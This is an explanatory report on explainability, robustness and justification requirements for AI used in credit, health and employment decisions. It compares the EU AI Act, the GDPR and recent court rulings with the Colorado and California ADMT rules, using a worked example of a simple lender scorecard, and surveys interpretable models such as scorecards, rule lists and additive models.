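# Explainability and robustness standards for AI in credit, health and employment decisions

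## What explanation, robustness and justification mean

Banks, hospitals and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which patient a nurse checks first and whose application a recruiter reads. Most of these systems rest on a statistical model, a formula or program that a developer fits to records of past cases and then applies to new ones. Some models are short enough to write on an index card. Others combine thousands of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and are called black boxes because nobody can follow how they turn a given input into an output.

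Laws, regulators and critics demand that these systems be explainable and robust. Explainability means that somebody can say what produced an output, and robustness means that the model keeps working when conditions change. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the demand for explainability to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that had a substantial explanation component. Explainability and robustness both appear among the characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising. The same debates also involve a third idea, justification, which is often called explainability or robustness. Justification means having a good reason for a decision, which a lender can lack even when it can completely explain a refusal.

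### Predictions, decisions and stakes

A model's prediction is a number that estimates something unknown, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A decision is what somebody does with that number. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, put a step they call assessment between the two, typically a cut-off that sorts predictions into high and low risk. The outcome, such as whether the borrower defaulted within two years, comes last, and the prediction affects it only through the assessment and the decision.

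A small invented lender shows the steps in numbers. Every applicant starts at 700 points, and a higher score means a lower expected risk of default. The model takes off 40 points for a late payment in the past year, 30 for card utilisation above 80% (the share of the card limit that the applicant has drawn), and 20 for less than a year in the current job. It takes off a further 50 if late payment and high utilisation occur together. With L, U and J equal to 1 where the mark is present and 0 where it is absent:

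score = 700 − 40L − 30U − 20J − 50LU

The pass mark is 600. Three yes-or-no marks allow eight profiles.

| Score | Late payment in past year | Utilisation above 80% | Under a year in job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | no | no | no | approve |
| 680 | no | no | yes | approve |
| 670 | no | yes | no | approve |
| 660 | yes | no | no | approve |
| 650 | no | yes | yes | approve |
| 640 | yes | no | yes | approve |
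| 580 | yes | yes | no | refuse |
| 560 | yes | yes | yes | refuse |

Ana, an applicant with all three marks against her, scores 560, and the lender refuses her. Only the two failing profiles trigger the extra 50-point penalty. Without it, they would score 630 and 610 and pass.

Ana's refusal also depended on the pass mark of 600, which somebody at the lender chose. With a pass mark of 550, she would have got the loan with the same score of 560, so explaining the score only partly explains the refusal. The lender will also never learn whether it was right about her, because an applicant without a loan cannot repay or default. Raji and colleagues describe the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have turned up for trial.

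A decision is high-stakes when it seriously affects an individual who cannot easily reverse or contest it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, say that contesting a decision requires enough information to serve as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke it. Credit, health and employment decisions differ in these respects. A refused borrower may qualify elsewhere or later, but nobody can reverse a patient's death from a missed infection. A rejected job applicant can apply to other firms but may never find out that a model contributed to the rejection.

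Canada's federal government grades its own automated decisions on similar grounds. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire, with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, that assigns each system one of four impact levels. The questions cover effects on rights, health and economic interests, how long those effects last, and whether they are reversible. An earlier version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* put "reversible and brief" effects at the bottom of the scale and "irreversible and perpetual" ones at the top. However, the grade covers the whole project. The impact questions supply at most 52 of the 169 risk points, about 31%, which on their own reach only the second level, so a grave effect on individuals is not enough to earn a high grade.

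### Explanations and the models they describe

*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) finds no consensus on what transparency, interpretability and explainability mean, and notes that some writers use the terms interchangeably. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) compares two official definitions. The one US agencies use concerns how a system turns inputs into outputs. The OECD's concerns whether the people affected can understand how the result came about, so a system could easily meet the US definition and fail the OECD's.

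An explanation is a statement of what produced a model's output. It can cover the model in general (a global explanation) or one case (a local one). The local explanation of Ana's score is that she lost 40 points for the late payment, 30 for utilisation, 20 for the new job and 50 for the combination. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions. The list of deductions partly answers the first, but it gives Ana no evidence that people with her record default more often, let alone that she would.

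An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how the inputs become the output. The example lender's formula is interpretable. Schnurr also counts decision trees and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Publishing a model does not make it interpretable. Schnurr gives the example of a large language model, which is completely specified by its billions of parameters, although a person would learn almost nothing from reading them.

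Developers use post-hoc explanations for black-box models, computing them with a second method after the model has been built. Martens and colleagues stress that this adds a second system, which can be wrong about the model. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) distinguish between explanations that come from the decision process itself and rationalisations by a module that observes the process from outside. They add that the person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is.

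Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of what the model computed. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation sounds. If the lender told Ana that her income was too low, the explanation would sound reasonable, but it would be false because the formula contains no income term. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) suggests that a plausible but false explanation may be the worst case, since legal consequences can depend on whether the explanation is true. Anyone can find the error in Ana's case by looking at the formula, but a black box doesn't allow that check, and how to validate faithfulness is still an open problem. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers have to rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary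 between tasks and models.

### Accuracy, validity and robustness

Suppose the example lender replaced its formula with a thousand decision trees, which predicted default better on loans that the developers had held back for testing. The lender would have an accurate model that nobody could interpret. Huang and Grote describe the standard view in machine learning, which is that people can trust a model if it predicts accurately on cases it was not trained on, provided that the test set is large enough and future cases resemble it. On this view, whether anyone understands how the model works makes no difference to its reliability.

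A readable model can still be wrong. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) describes a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death, based on a dataset of 14,199 patients. Doctors could inspect the model, and inspection showed it had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying, when asthma actually raises it. The patients with asthma in the data had received aggressive treatment, which worked. A hospital that ranked patients by this score would have given those with asthma low priority. Because the model was readable, people found the error before it harmed anyone.

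The pneumonia model learned the pattern in its data correctly, but its score measured the risk of death given the care that patients had received, while the hospital wanted to know who needed care. The score therefore lacked validity, meaning that it did not measure what its users meant it to measure. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of tools that courts use to predict reoffending. Developers often train these tools on re-arrest because there are no records of undetected crimes. Police arrest some racial groups more often even for offences that all groups commit at similar rates, so a tool can predict re-arrest well and reoffending badly. Accuracy figures will not reveal this problem, because they also compare the score with re-arrest.

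Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions or inputs change. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the word means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances it must withstand. A common rule of thumb is that small changes in input should cause only small changes in output. The example lender's formula looks fragile by that rule. If an applicant with a late payment and a long-held job cuts their utilisation from 81% to 79%, their score rises from 580 to 660 and the refusal becomes an approval. Tamponi and colleagues consider the rule too abstract to be much use, and the example supports their view. The lender needs to know whether its scores still separate safe borrowers from risky ones when unemployment rises, or when applicants learn to pay down their cards the week before they apply.

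Rising unemployment would be an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the cases it is now applied to. Even moving a model to a new site can expose weaknesses that the developer's figures did not show. Raji and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reported area under the curve was above 0.80, meaning that it scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it in more than 80% of such pairs. When outside researchers tested the tool, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised too many false alarms.

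### Justification

A justification consists of reasons that show a decision was acceptable, regardless of how it was made. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) also holds that a justification is about why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. If a loan officer refuses an applicant on a hunch and later discovers large hidden debts, the debts justify the refusal without explaining why the officer made it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) instead treats explanation as one component of a justification, to which the decision-maker must add an argument that the result was right and just. Sheh and Monteath use "justification" for any explanation of a specific decision, which is close to what most people would call a local explanation.

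A faithful explanation can also describe an unacceptable rule, as a case before a Finnish tribunal shows. In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a customer credit for an online purchase. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the company's scoring method used gender, age, language and place of residence, and that the company did not look at the customer's finances. The tribunal found direct multiple discrimination. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that in 2018 the tribunal told the company to stop using the method, under threat of a 100,000-euro fine. A faithful explanation of the refusal would have listed those four factors and so supported the customer's case.

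Finland's data protection ombudsman addressed disclosure separately, ordering the lender to give the applicant information on the logic of the automated decision, according to EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. Lenders can still neglect the tribunal's question of whether the criteria were lawful. The Finnish financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, has told banks that they may use legally prohibited criteria as inputs only where the law provides a ground for the different treatment. Yet a review that FIN-FSA (2026) released in April found that some credit institutions had never assessed their scoring criteria against equality law.

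Huang and Grote divide justification into an epistemic part (is the model reliable?) and a moral part (is its use fair and legitimate?). For the example lender, the epistemic part would require repayment records showing that the extra 50 points track real losses. The moral part would depend on whether it is fair to penalise the same financial trouble twice. They apply both parts to the model's use across everyone it scores, but acknowledge an opposing view that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, focuses more on the individual borrower. He argues that a borrower who receives a list of weights often learns nothing usable, and that a right to explanation protects borrowers only if it also includes a legal justification.

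### Who needs what

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) sorts an AI system's stakeholders into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In EU law, the deployer uses the system and the provider develops it. In credit, health and hiring, four audiences have different needs.

The person affected needs reasons about their own case in language they can follow. Some reasons help the person seek recourse, which is a change they can make that would reverse the decision. If Ana pays her card down below 80%, she scores 640 and passes. Other reasons help her contest the refusal, for instance if the late payment on her file belongs to somebody else. Martens and colleagues give the example of an applicant who would have got the loan with $200 more income. Sending that applicant a ranking of the top 100 factors would not help.

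A loan officer, doctor or recruiter who works with an AI system's score needs to know what it means, for which people it works badly, and when to overrule it. Martens and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation may lead a doctor to follow flawed treatment advice.

The internal validator is an employee who tests the model but had no part in building it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that banking guidelines on model risk expect validators to judge whether a model is suitable and conceptually sound. To do this, they need the formula or code, the data, the assumptions and the test results. At the example lender, the validator is the one who should ask where the 50 points came from.

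A regulator or court needs records good enough to check what the institution asserts, including whether the rule was lawful. Guidance from the international body of insurance supervisors, reproduced by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, says that supervisors and auditors need fuller technical information than policyholders do. According to Huang and Grote, the person who contests a decision has to find the error in it, whereas developers and institutions have to show that the model is reliable, and the public is entitled to assurance that qualified people have checked. Ana can recognise a late payment wrongly recorded in her file, but she cannot work out from that file whether borrowers like her default often enough to warrant the extra penalty.

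## What general AI and data law requires

Four general regimes matter most for credit, health and employment decisions. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and run high-risk systems. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that companies make from their personal data, with or without AI. Colorado and California rules that take effect on 1 January 2027 regulate "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), a term broad enough to include a simple scoring formula. Sector rules, such as the US Regulation B on reasons for refusing credit, also apply.

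### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses, including scoring people's creditworthiness, recruiting and managing workers, and triaging emergency patients. Most medical AI instead comes under the Act as part of a product that already needs outside certification.

Legislators postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, which had been due to comply in August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that launches a scoring model in November 2027 and does not substantially modify it could therefore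 use it for years without meeting the duties.

It is also unclear whether the Act would cover the example lender. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. If an analyst fitted the deductions to repayment records, the formula might qualify. If a credit committee chose the numbers, it probably would not, because a recital to the Act excludes rules that people alone have defined. The discussion below assumes that the formula qualifies.

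**Article 13** requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, known risks and, "where applicable", any technical means of explaining the output. A provider whose system has no such means could argue that the last item does not apply. The Act does not specify how much transparency is enough, or what a deployer must be able to do to count as interpreting an output. Article 13 does not require the provider to give any information to the person affected. The example lender developed its own score, so it is both provider and deployer, and would be writing the instructions for its own loan officers.

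Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act has no test of whether oversight works, sets no minimum time per case, and does not require deployers to check whether their staff would catch a planted error. A loan officer who can override the score but never does may well satisfy the Act's wording.

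**Article 15** requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but sets no thresholds. The provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions. The article partly provides the specific definition of robustness that Tamponi and colleagues favour. As Osborne Clarke's text shows, it mentions errors and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, tampering with training data, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not limit how much performance a system may lose under any of them.

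Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The example lender could create such a loop if it refitted its formula every year on its repayment records. Those records cover only approved applicants, so its past refusals would shape its future scores. The article leaves open whether a system that staff refit yearly counts as one that keeps learning.

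Supervisors have stronger rights to information than anyone else. The provider must keep technical documentation for 10 years and automatic logs for at least six months. Banks can keep these records within the files that financial law already requires. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must give it the information it needs to check compliance, but people affected by the system's decisions have no right to see the documentation or logs.

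Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision demand from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers nearly all the high-risk uses listed in Annex III but not AI inside regulated products, so a patient could not use it to ask about a diagnostic device. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

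Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer, and "main elements" could mean just Ana's score and the pass mark, or it could include every deduction and the reason for the pass mark. When the right begins is also open to some argument. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the technical requirements, so a claimant might say that the postponement does not affect it. The lender would reply that nobody can enforce a right that depends on high-risk status before the high-risk rules apply.

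### Standards that would fill the gaps

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the matching legal requirement. The Commission originally asked for the AI standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline. At the end of 2025 they were still working on the two drafts most relevant to this report, prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight and prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness. Orrick reports that problems with standards contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product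 law, so that a manufacturer can follow a single set.

ISO and IEC have already published several international documents on AI. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes objectives and methods for explainability, and ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) classifies the information that a transparent system should provide. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers how to measure the performance of classification models. A lender can learn from these documents how to measure and document a model. However, they do not specify how accurate a credit score has to be, and following them does not by itself bring the legal presumption.

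### The GDPR and two court rulings

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so Europeans can ask for an explanation before December 2027. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right of access, which in these cases includes "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

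In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice closed much of a gap that had seemed to give lenders an easy way around these rules (case C-634/21). If a credit agency computed the score and a bank made the decision, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could say that a person had been involved. In the case, a woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret.

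The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that any other reading would leave the applicant without protection, because the bank usually does not know how the agency computed the score. They did not define "strongly". The ruling clearly covers a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off, but it may not cover one that treats the score as one of ten inputs.

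In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court held that the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Lawyers had disputed this for years because the plainest mention of the right is in a recital, which is not binding. The case arose when a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court said a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough.

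The Court suggested that a company could instead tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and the example lender can produce one with a single subtraction per case. It is much harder for a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, where many different changes might reverse the refusal. The Court didn't specify which of those changes the company should tell the person about.

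Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied access where disclosure would endanger them. The Court rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can therefore check whether the secret is real, a safeguard the German applicant could not count on when SCHUFA refused her.

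### What triggers the Colorado and California rules

Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, drops the earlier law's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, focuses on notifying people of adverse outcomes. It applies where the output of automated decision-making technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning the output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome.

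California's trigger is much narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that an ADMT there must "substantially replace" human decision-making. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. They also bind only businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act. To be covered, a business must have annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado has no size threshold and includes non-profits.

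Suppose a loan officer at the example lender reads Ana's whole file, considers her 560 points and refuses her. If the officer did this properly, California's rules would not apply, but Colorado's probably would. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) says that Colorado's interim draft rules of 6 October presume material influence if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. The lender could rebut this presumption with evidence of independent judgement. One example in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) is a decision-maker who recorded a view before seeing the output.

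Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even if the officer would have refused Ana anyway. That is true, but only the lender has the evidence of how its officer decided, so it seems reasonable to make the lender produce it. The Chamber's request to exempt tools that apply cut-offs people set in advance is harder to defend, because it would probably take the example lender outside the Act altogether, even if its formula and pass mark settled every application.

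### What the two states make companies disclose

Colorado and California both require companies to give notice before they use automated decision-making technology (ADMT). In Colorado, this can be a prominent public notice that the company uses ADMT, with instructions for finding out more. In California, the business must give notice before or when it collects the data, and the notice must describe which categories of information affect the output, how the business uses the output, and what happens to people who opt out.

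Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a Colorado deployer must send a plain-language description of the decision and of the part the automated decision-making technology played. It must also explain the person's rights and how to ask for the tool's name, version, developer and data sources. The statute does not expressly require reasons, but the draft rules would. The Colorado Department of Law first published them in August as *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). A deployer would have to state the principal reasons specifically, and citing its "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. If a score was among the reasons, the notice would have to give the score and the data behind it. It would also have to name any factor that led to automatic denial.

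The August draft addresses the black-box problem unusually directly. A deployer that cannot accurately explain why the ADMT influenced the decision does not comply. But the draft requires little detail, accepting "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough even though this doesn't tell the applicant how much either factor mattered.

California gives people a right of access. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it covers the purpose of the system, the parameters and specific output for that person, the outcome, and how the business used the output. As written, it covers more of the computation than Colorado's statute does, but people have to ask for the information.

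The two regimes also treat trade secrets differently from the EU Court. In Colorado, the company decides what to withhold and must tell the consumer that it has withheld something. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so the consumer cannot sue under it to challenge the company's decision.

### Correction and human review

Colorado law lets people correct wrong facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the late payment on Ana's file belongs to somebody else, she can have it removed and ask for reconsideration, and she will score 650 and pass. Under the August draft, her word that the data is wrong would be enough if the lender got it from a third party and has no documents to support it. California has a general right to correct personal data, though its ADMT rules do not mention correction.

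California businesses must either let people opt out of automated decision-making technology or let them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Colorado requires human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a trained person who considers the available primary evidence and does not default to the system's output, but it offers no opt-out.

That review might not help Ana much. In an example in the August draft, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card and the customer asks for review. The reviewer may stop after finding that the ADMT worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. At the example lender, a reviewer would only have to confirm that the formula gives Ana 560 and that this is below the pass mark. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, under which reviewers must look at primary evidence. SIFMA (2026),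 a finance industry association, has asked for permission to refuse review of high-volume decisions such as credit card denials, as long as the notice states the criteria.

### Exemptions

Health has the widest exemptions. Colorado's Act largely excludes hospitals, insurers and others covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, as well as medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. Hospitals must still give patients a general notice that they use the technology the Act covers, and make fuller disclosures when they use it to decide eligibility for financial help. California's privacy act exempts most patient information that HIPAA governs. In Europe, Article 86 of the AI Act does not cover AI in medical devices, and Article 22 of the GDPR rarely applies where a doctor makes the decision. Patients therefore have weaker general rights to an explanation than borrowers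 do, although mistakes in their care are often harder to reverse.

Colorado partly exempts lenders. A refusal notice sent under federal law can also meet the state's notice requirement if it includes the information Colorado requires. California's privacy act does not cover personal data subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including much of the data banks hold on their borrowers.

Employers are more exposed to these laws. Colorado's health exemption does not cover a hospital's own hiring. In another example in the August draft, an employer that uses an ADMT to pick 10 interviewees from 87 applicants would have to send 77 notices. California does not require an opt-out or appeal for a hiring tool that solely assesses ability to perform the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

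### Colorado's unfinished rules and the xAI lawsuit

The Colorado statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. On the *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the attorney general promised a revised draft by 23 September, but the interim draft came out on 6 October. The rules were still not final when the public hearing took place on 26 October. At that stage, business groups asked for more time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports, while EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined consumer groups in asking for stronger rules.

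The interim draft kept the requirement to disclose a person's score on request. Crenshaw wants to remove that requirement because competitors or fraudsters could use scores to reconstruct a model. One score would reveal little about the example lender's formula, but someone who collected all eight possible scores could work out every deduction.

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the litigation was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. It is not clear what that means for 2027, since Colorado has repealed the law that xAI attacked. Crenshaw's letter of 26 October complains that businesses have only a non-binding promise that the attorney general will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". That would be an odd complaint if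 a suspension already protected them, so companies would be unwise to count on one.

### What the lender would have to tell Ana

Assume that each law applied to the example lender and that it refused Ana automatically.

Under the GDPR, the lender should tell her that she scored 560, that it requires 600, and that the late payment, the high card utilisation and the new job lowered her score. It could follow the Court's suggestion by adding that she would have scored 640 with utilisation below 80%, or 650 without the late payment. More time in her job would have raised her score only to 580. Sending her only the formula would be risky, even though it is short. She could also contest the result and ask for a person to review her case.

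A less detailed letter might satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. It would say that an automated score decided the application, and that the main elements were her score, the pass mark and the three factors that counted against her. It is uncertain whether the lender would have to mention the 50-point penalty for the combination, although she would have passed without it.

In Colorado, the federal notice would normally give her the specific reasons. The lender would also tell her how to get the name, version and developer of the scoring system and the sources of its data, and how to seek correction or review. If the final rules follow the drafts, she could obtain the 560 through an access request. In California, she could ask for her score, the parameters that produced it and an explanation of how the lender used it, which should reveal the 50 points. The lender would also have to offer her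 an opt-out or an appeal.

Side by side, the duties under the four regimes look like this:

| Rule | Who can claim it | What they get | When | How precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | Instructions for interpreting the output | With the system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | "Sufficiently" transparent, with no measure |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Deployer's overseers | A system they can understand, override and stop | During use, from the same dates | No test of whether oversight works |
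| AI Act, Article 15 | Deployer, and authorities on request | Declared accuracy; a robust and secure system | Throughout the system's life, from the same dates | "Appropriate" level, no thresholds |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by an Annex III system | The system's role and the decision's main elements | On request, no deadline | "Clear and meaningful" |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Person subject to a solely automated decision | How their data led to the result | Within a month of asking, extendable by two | Intelligible; a complex formula alone is not enough |
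| GDPR, Article 22 | Person subject to a solely automated decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions | After the decision | No standard for the review |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Person with an adverse outcome | Description of the decision and the ADMT's role; correction; human review where reasonable | Description within 30 days; the rest on request | Principal reasons and score only through the draft rules |
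| California ADMT rules | Consumer of a covered business | Notice; access to parameters and output; opt-out or appeal | Notice before use; access on request | The person's own output and how the business used it |

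## Models that can be read directly

The example lender could write all of those letters with simple arithmetic, because its formula shows how each decision was reached. Scorecards, short rule lists, small decision trees and additive models can be read the same way. They differ mainly in how complicated a pattern they can express while staying readable.

### Scorecards, rules and trees

A scorecard adds or subtracts points for each fact about a person. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces handmade scorecards back to at least 1928, when a model of parole violations gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone could have followed that model's arithmetic, but that did not make its criteria fair.

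A computer can also choose the points. An algorithm called RiskSLIM searches whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the scorecard with the lowest value of

prediction error + λ × number of factors used

where λ is the price of adding a factor. The same idea works for rule lists, with the number of rules in place of the number of factors. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to earn its place. These searches are computationally hard, but Rudin reports that current algorithms can finish them in minutes when the number of factors is moderate.

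One such search, on data from Broward County in Florida, produced a list of three rules. The list predicts that a released defendant will be arrested within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. According to Rudin, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that takes more than 130 inputs.

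A decision tree arranges rules as a series of branching questions. The example lender's decisions need only one rule: refuse applicants who have both a late payment and utilisation above 80%, and approve everyone else. This gives the same decision as the formula for all eight profiles. It also shows that the 20-point deduction for a new job never changes a decision while the pass mark is 600, which is hard to see in the list of deductions. However, the rule can't rank the applicants it approves, so a lender that charges riskier borrowers more interest would still need the score.

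### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces fixed points with a curve for each factor. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, add optional terms for pairs of factors:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is the starting value, fⱼ is the curve for factor j, and fⱼₖ is the extra effect of factors j and k together. The function g puts the outcome on a scale where effects can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds for a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pairwise terms. A person can read each curve as a graph and each pairwise term as a heat map.

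The example lender's formula has this form, with points in place of log odds, one term for each of the three marks, and −50LU as its only pairwise term. The curve for utilisation is flat at zero up to 80% utilisation and then drops to −30. The formula needs the pairwise term because a late payment lowers the score by 40 points when utilisation is low and by 90 when it is high, and no single curve for late payments can produce both numbers.

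With more factors, somebody has to decide which pairs to include. Caruana and colleagues fit the single-factor curves first, then look for pairs that explain the remaining error, and keep as many as improve predictions on held-out data. Their pneumonia model used 10 of 1,035 possible pairs.

### Monotonic constraints

A curve that follows the data closely can bend in ways that are hard to justify. If the few borrowers with six late payments happened to repay, the fitted score might be higher for six late payments than for five. A monotonic constraint prevents this by not letting the curve change direction.

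*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of default risk that uses overlapping steps to ensure that a better outside credit rating never raises the risk score. Higher ratings are safer. The model adds 0.782 to the score if the rating is below 64, 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81, and subtracts 1.094 for everyone who has a rating. For an applicant rated 33, all four steps apply and the rating contributes 1.799 to the score. For an applicant rated 65, the first step doesn't apply and the rating contributes 1.017. The constraint holds because no step can be negative.

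The guarantee covers two applicants who are identical in every other respect. It doesn't ensure that the steps are the right size or that the developer chose the right direction. In Chen and colleagues' model it doesn't cover missing values either, so an applicant with no record could score better than one with a bad record. Pairwise terms need the constraint too. If the example lender's last term were +50LU, the late-payment term would still subtract 40 points, but an applicant with high utilisation would gain 10 points overall by paying late.

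The constraint does not necessarily make a model less accurate. On Chen and colleagues' data, a constrained additive model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.805, compared with 0.801 for an unconstrained logistic regression on the same steps.

### The pneumonia model

The model that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia followed work from the mid-1990s, when researchers wanted to predict which patients a hospital should admit. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers rejected it. A separate rule-based system had learned that asthma lowers risk, and they assumed the network had too. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem but could not tell what else in the network needed fixing. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern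 but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

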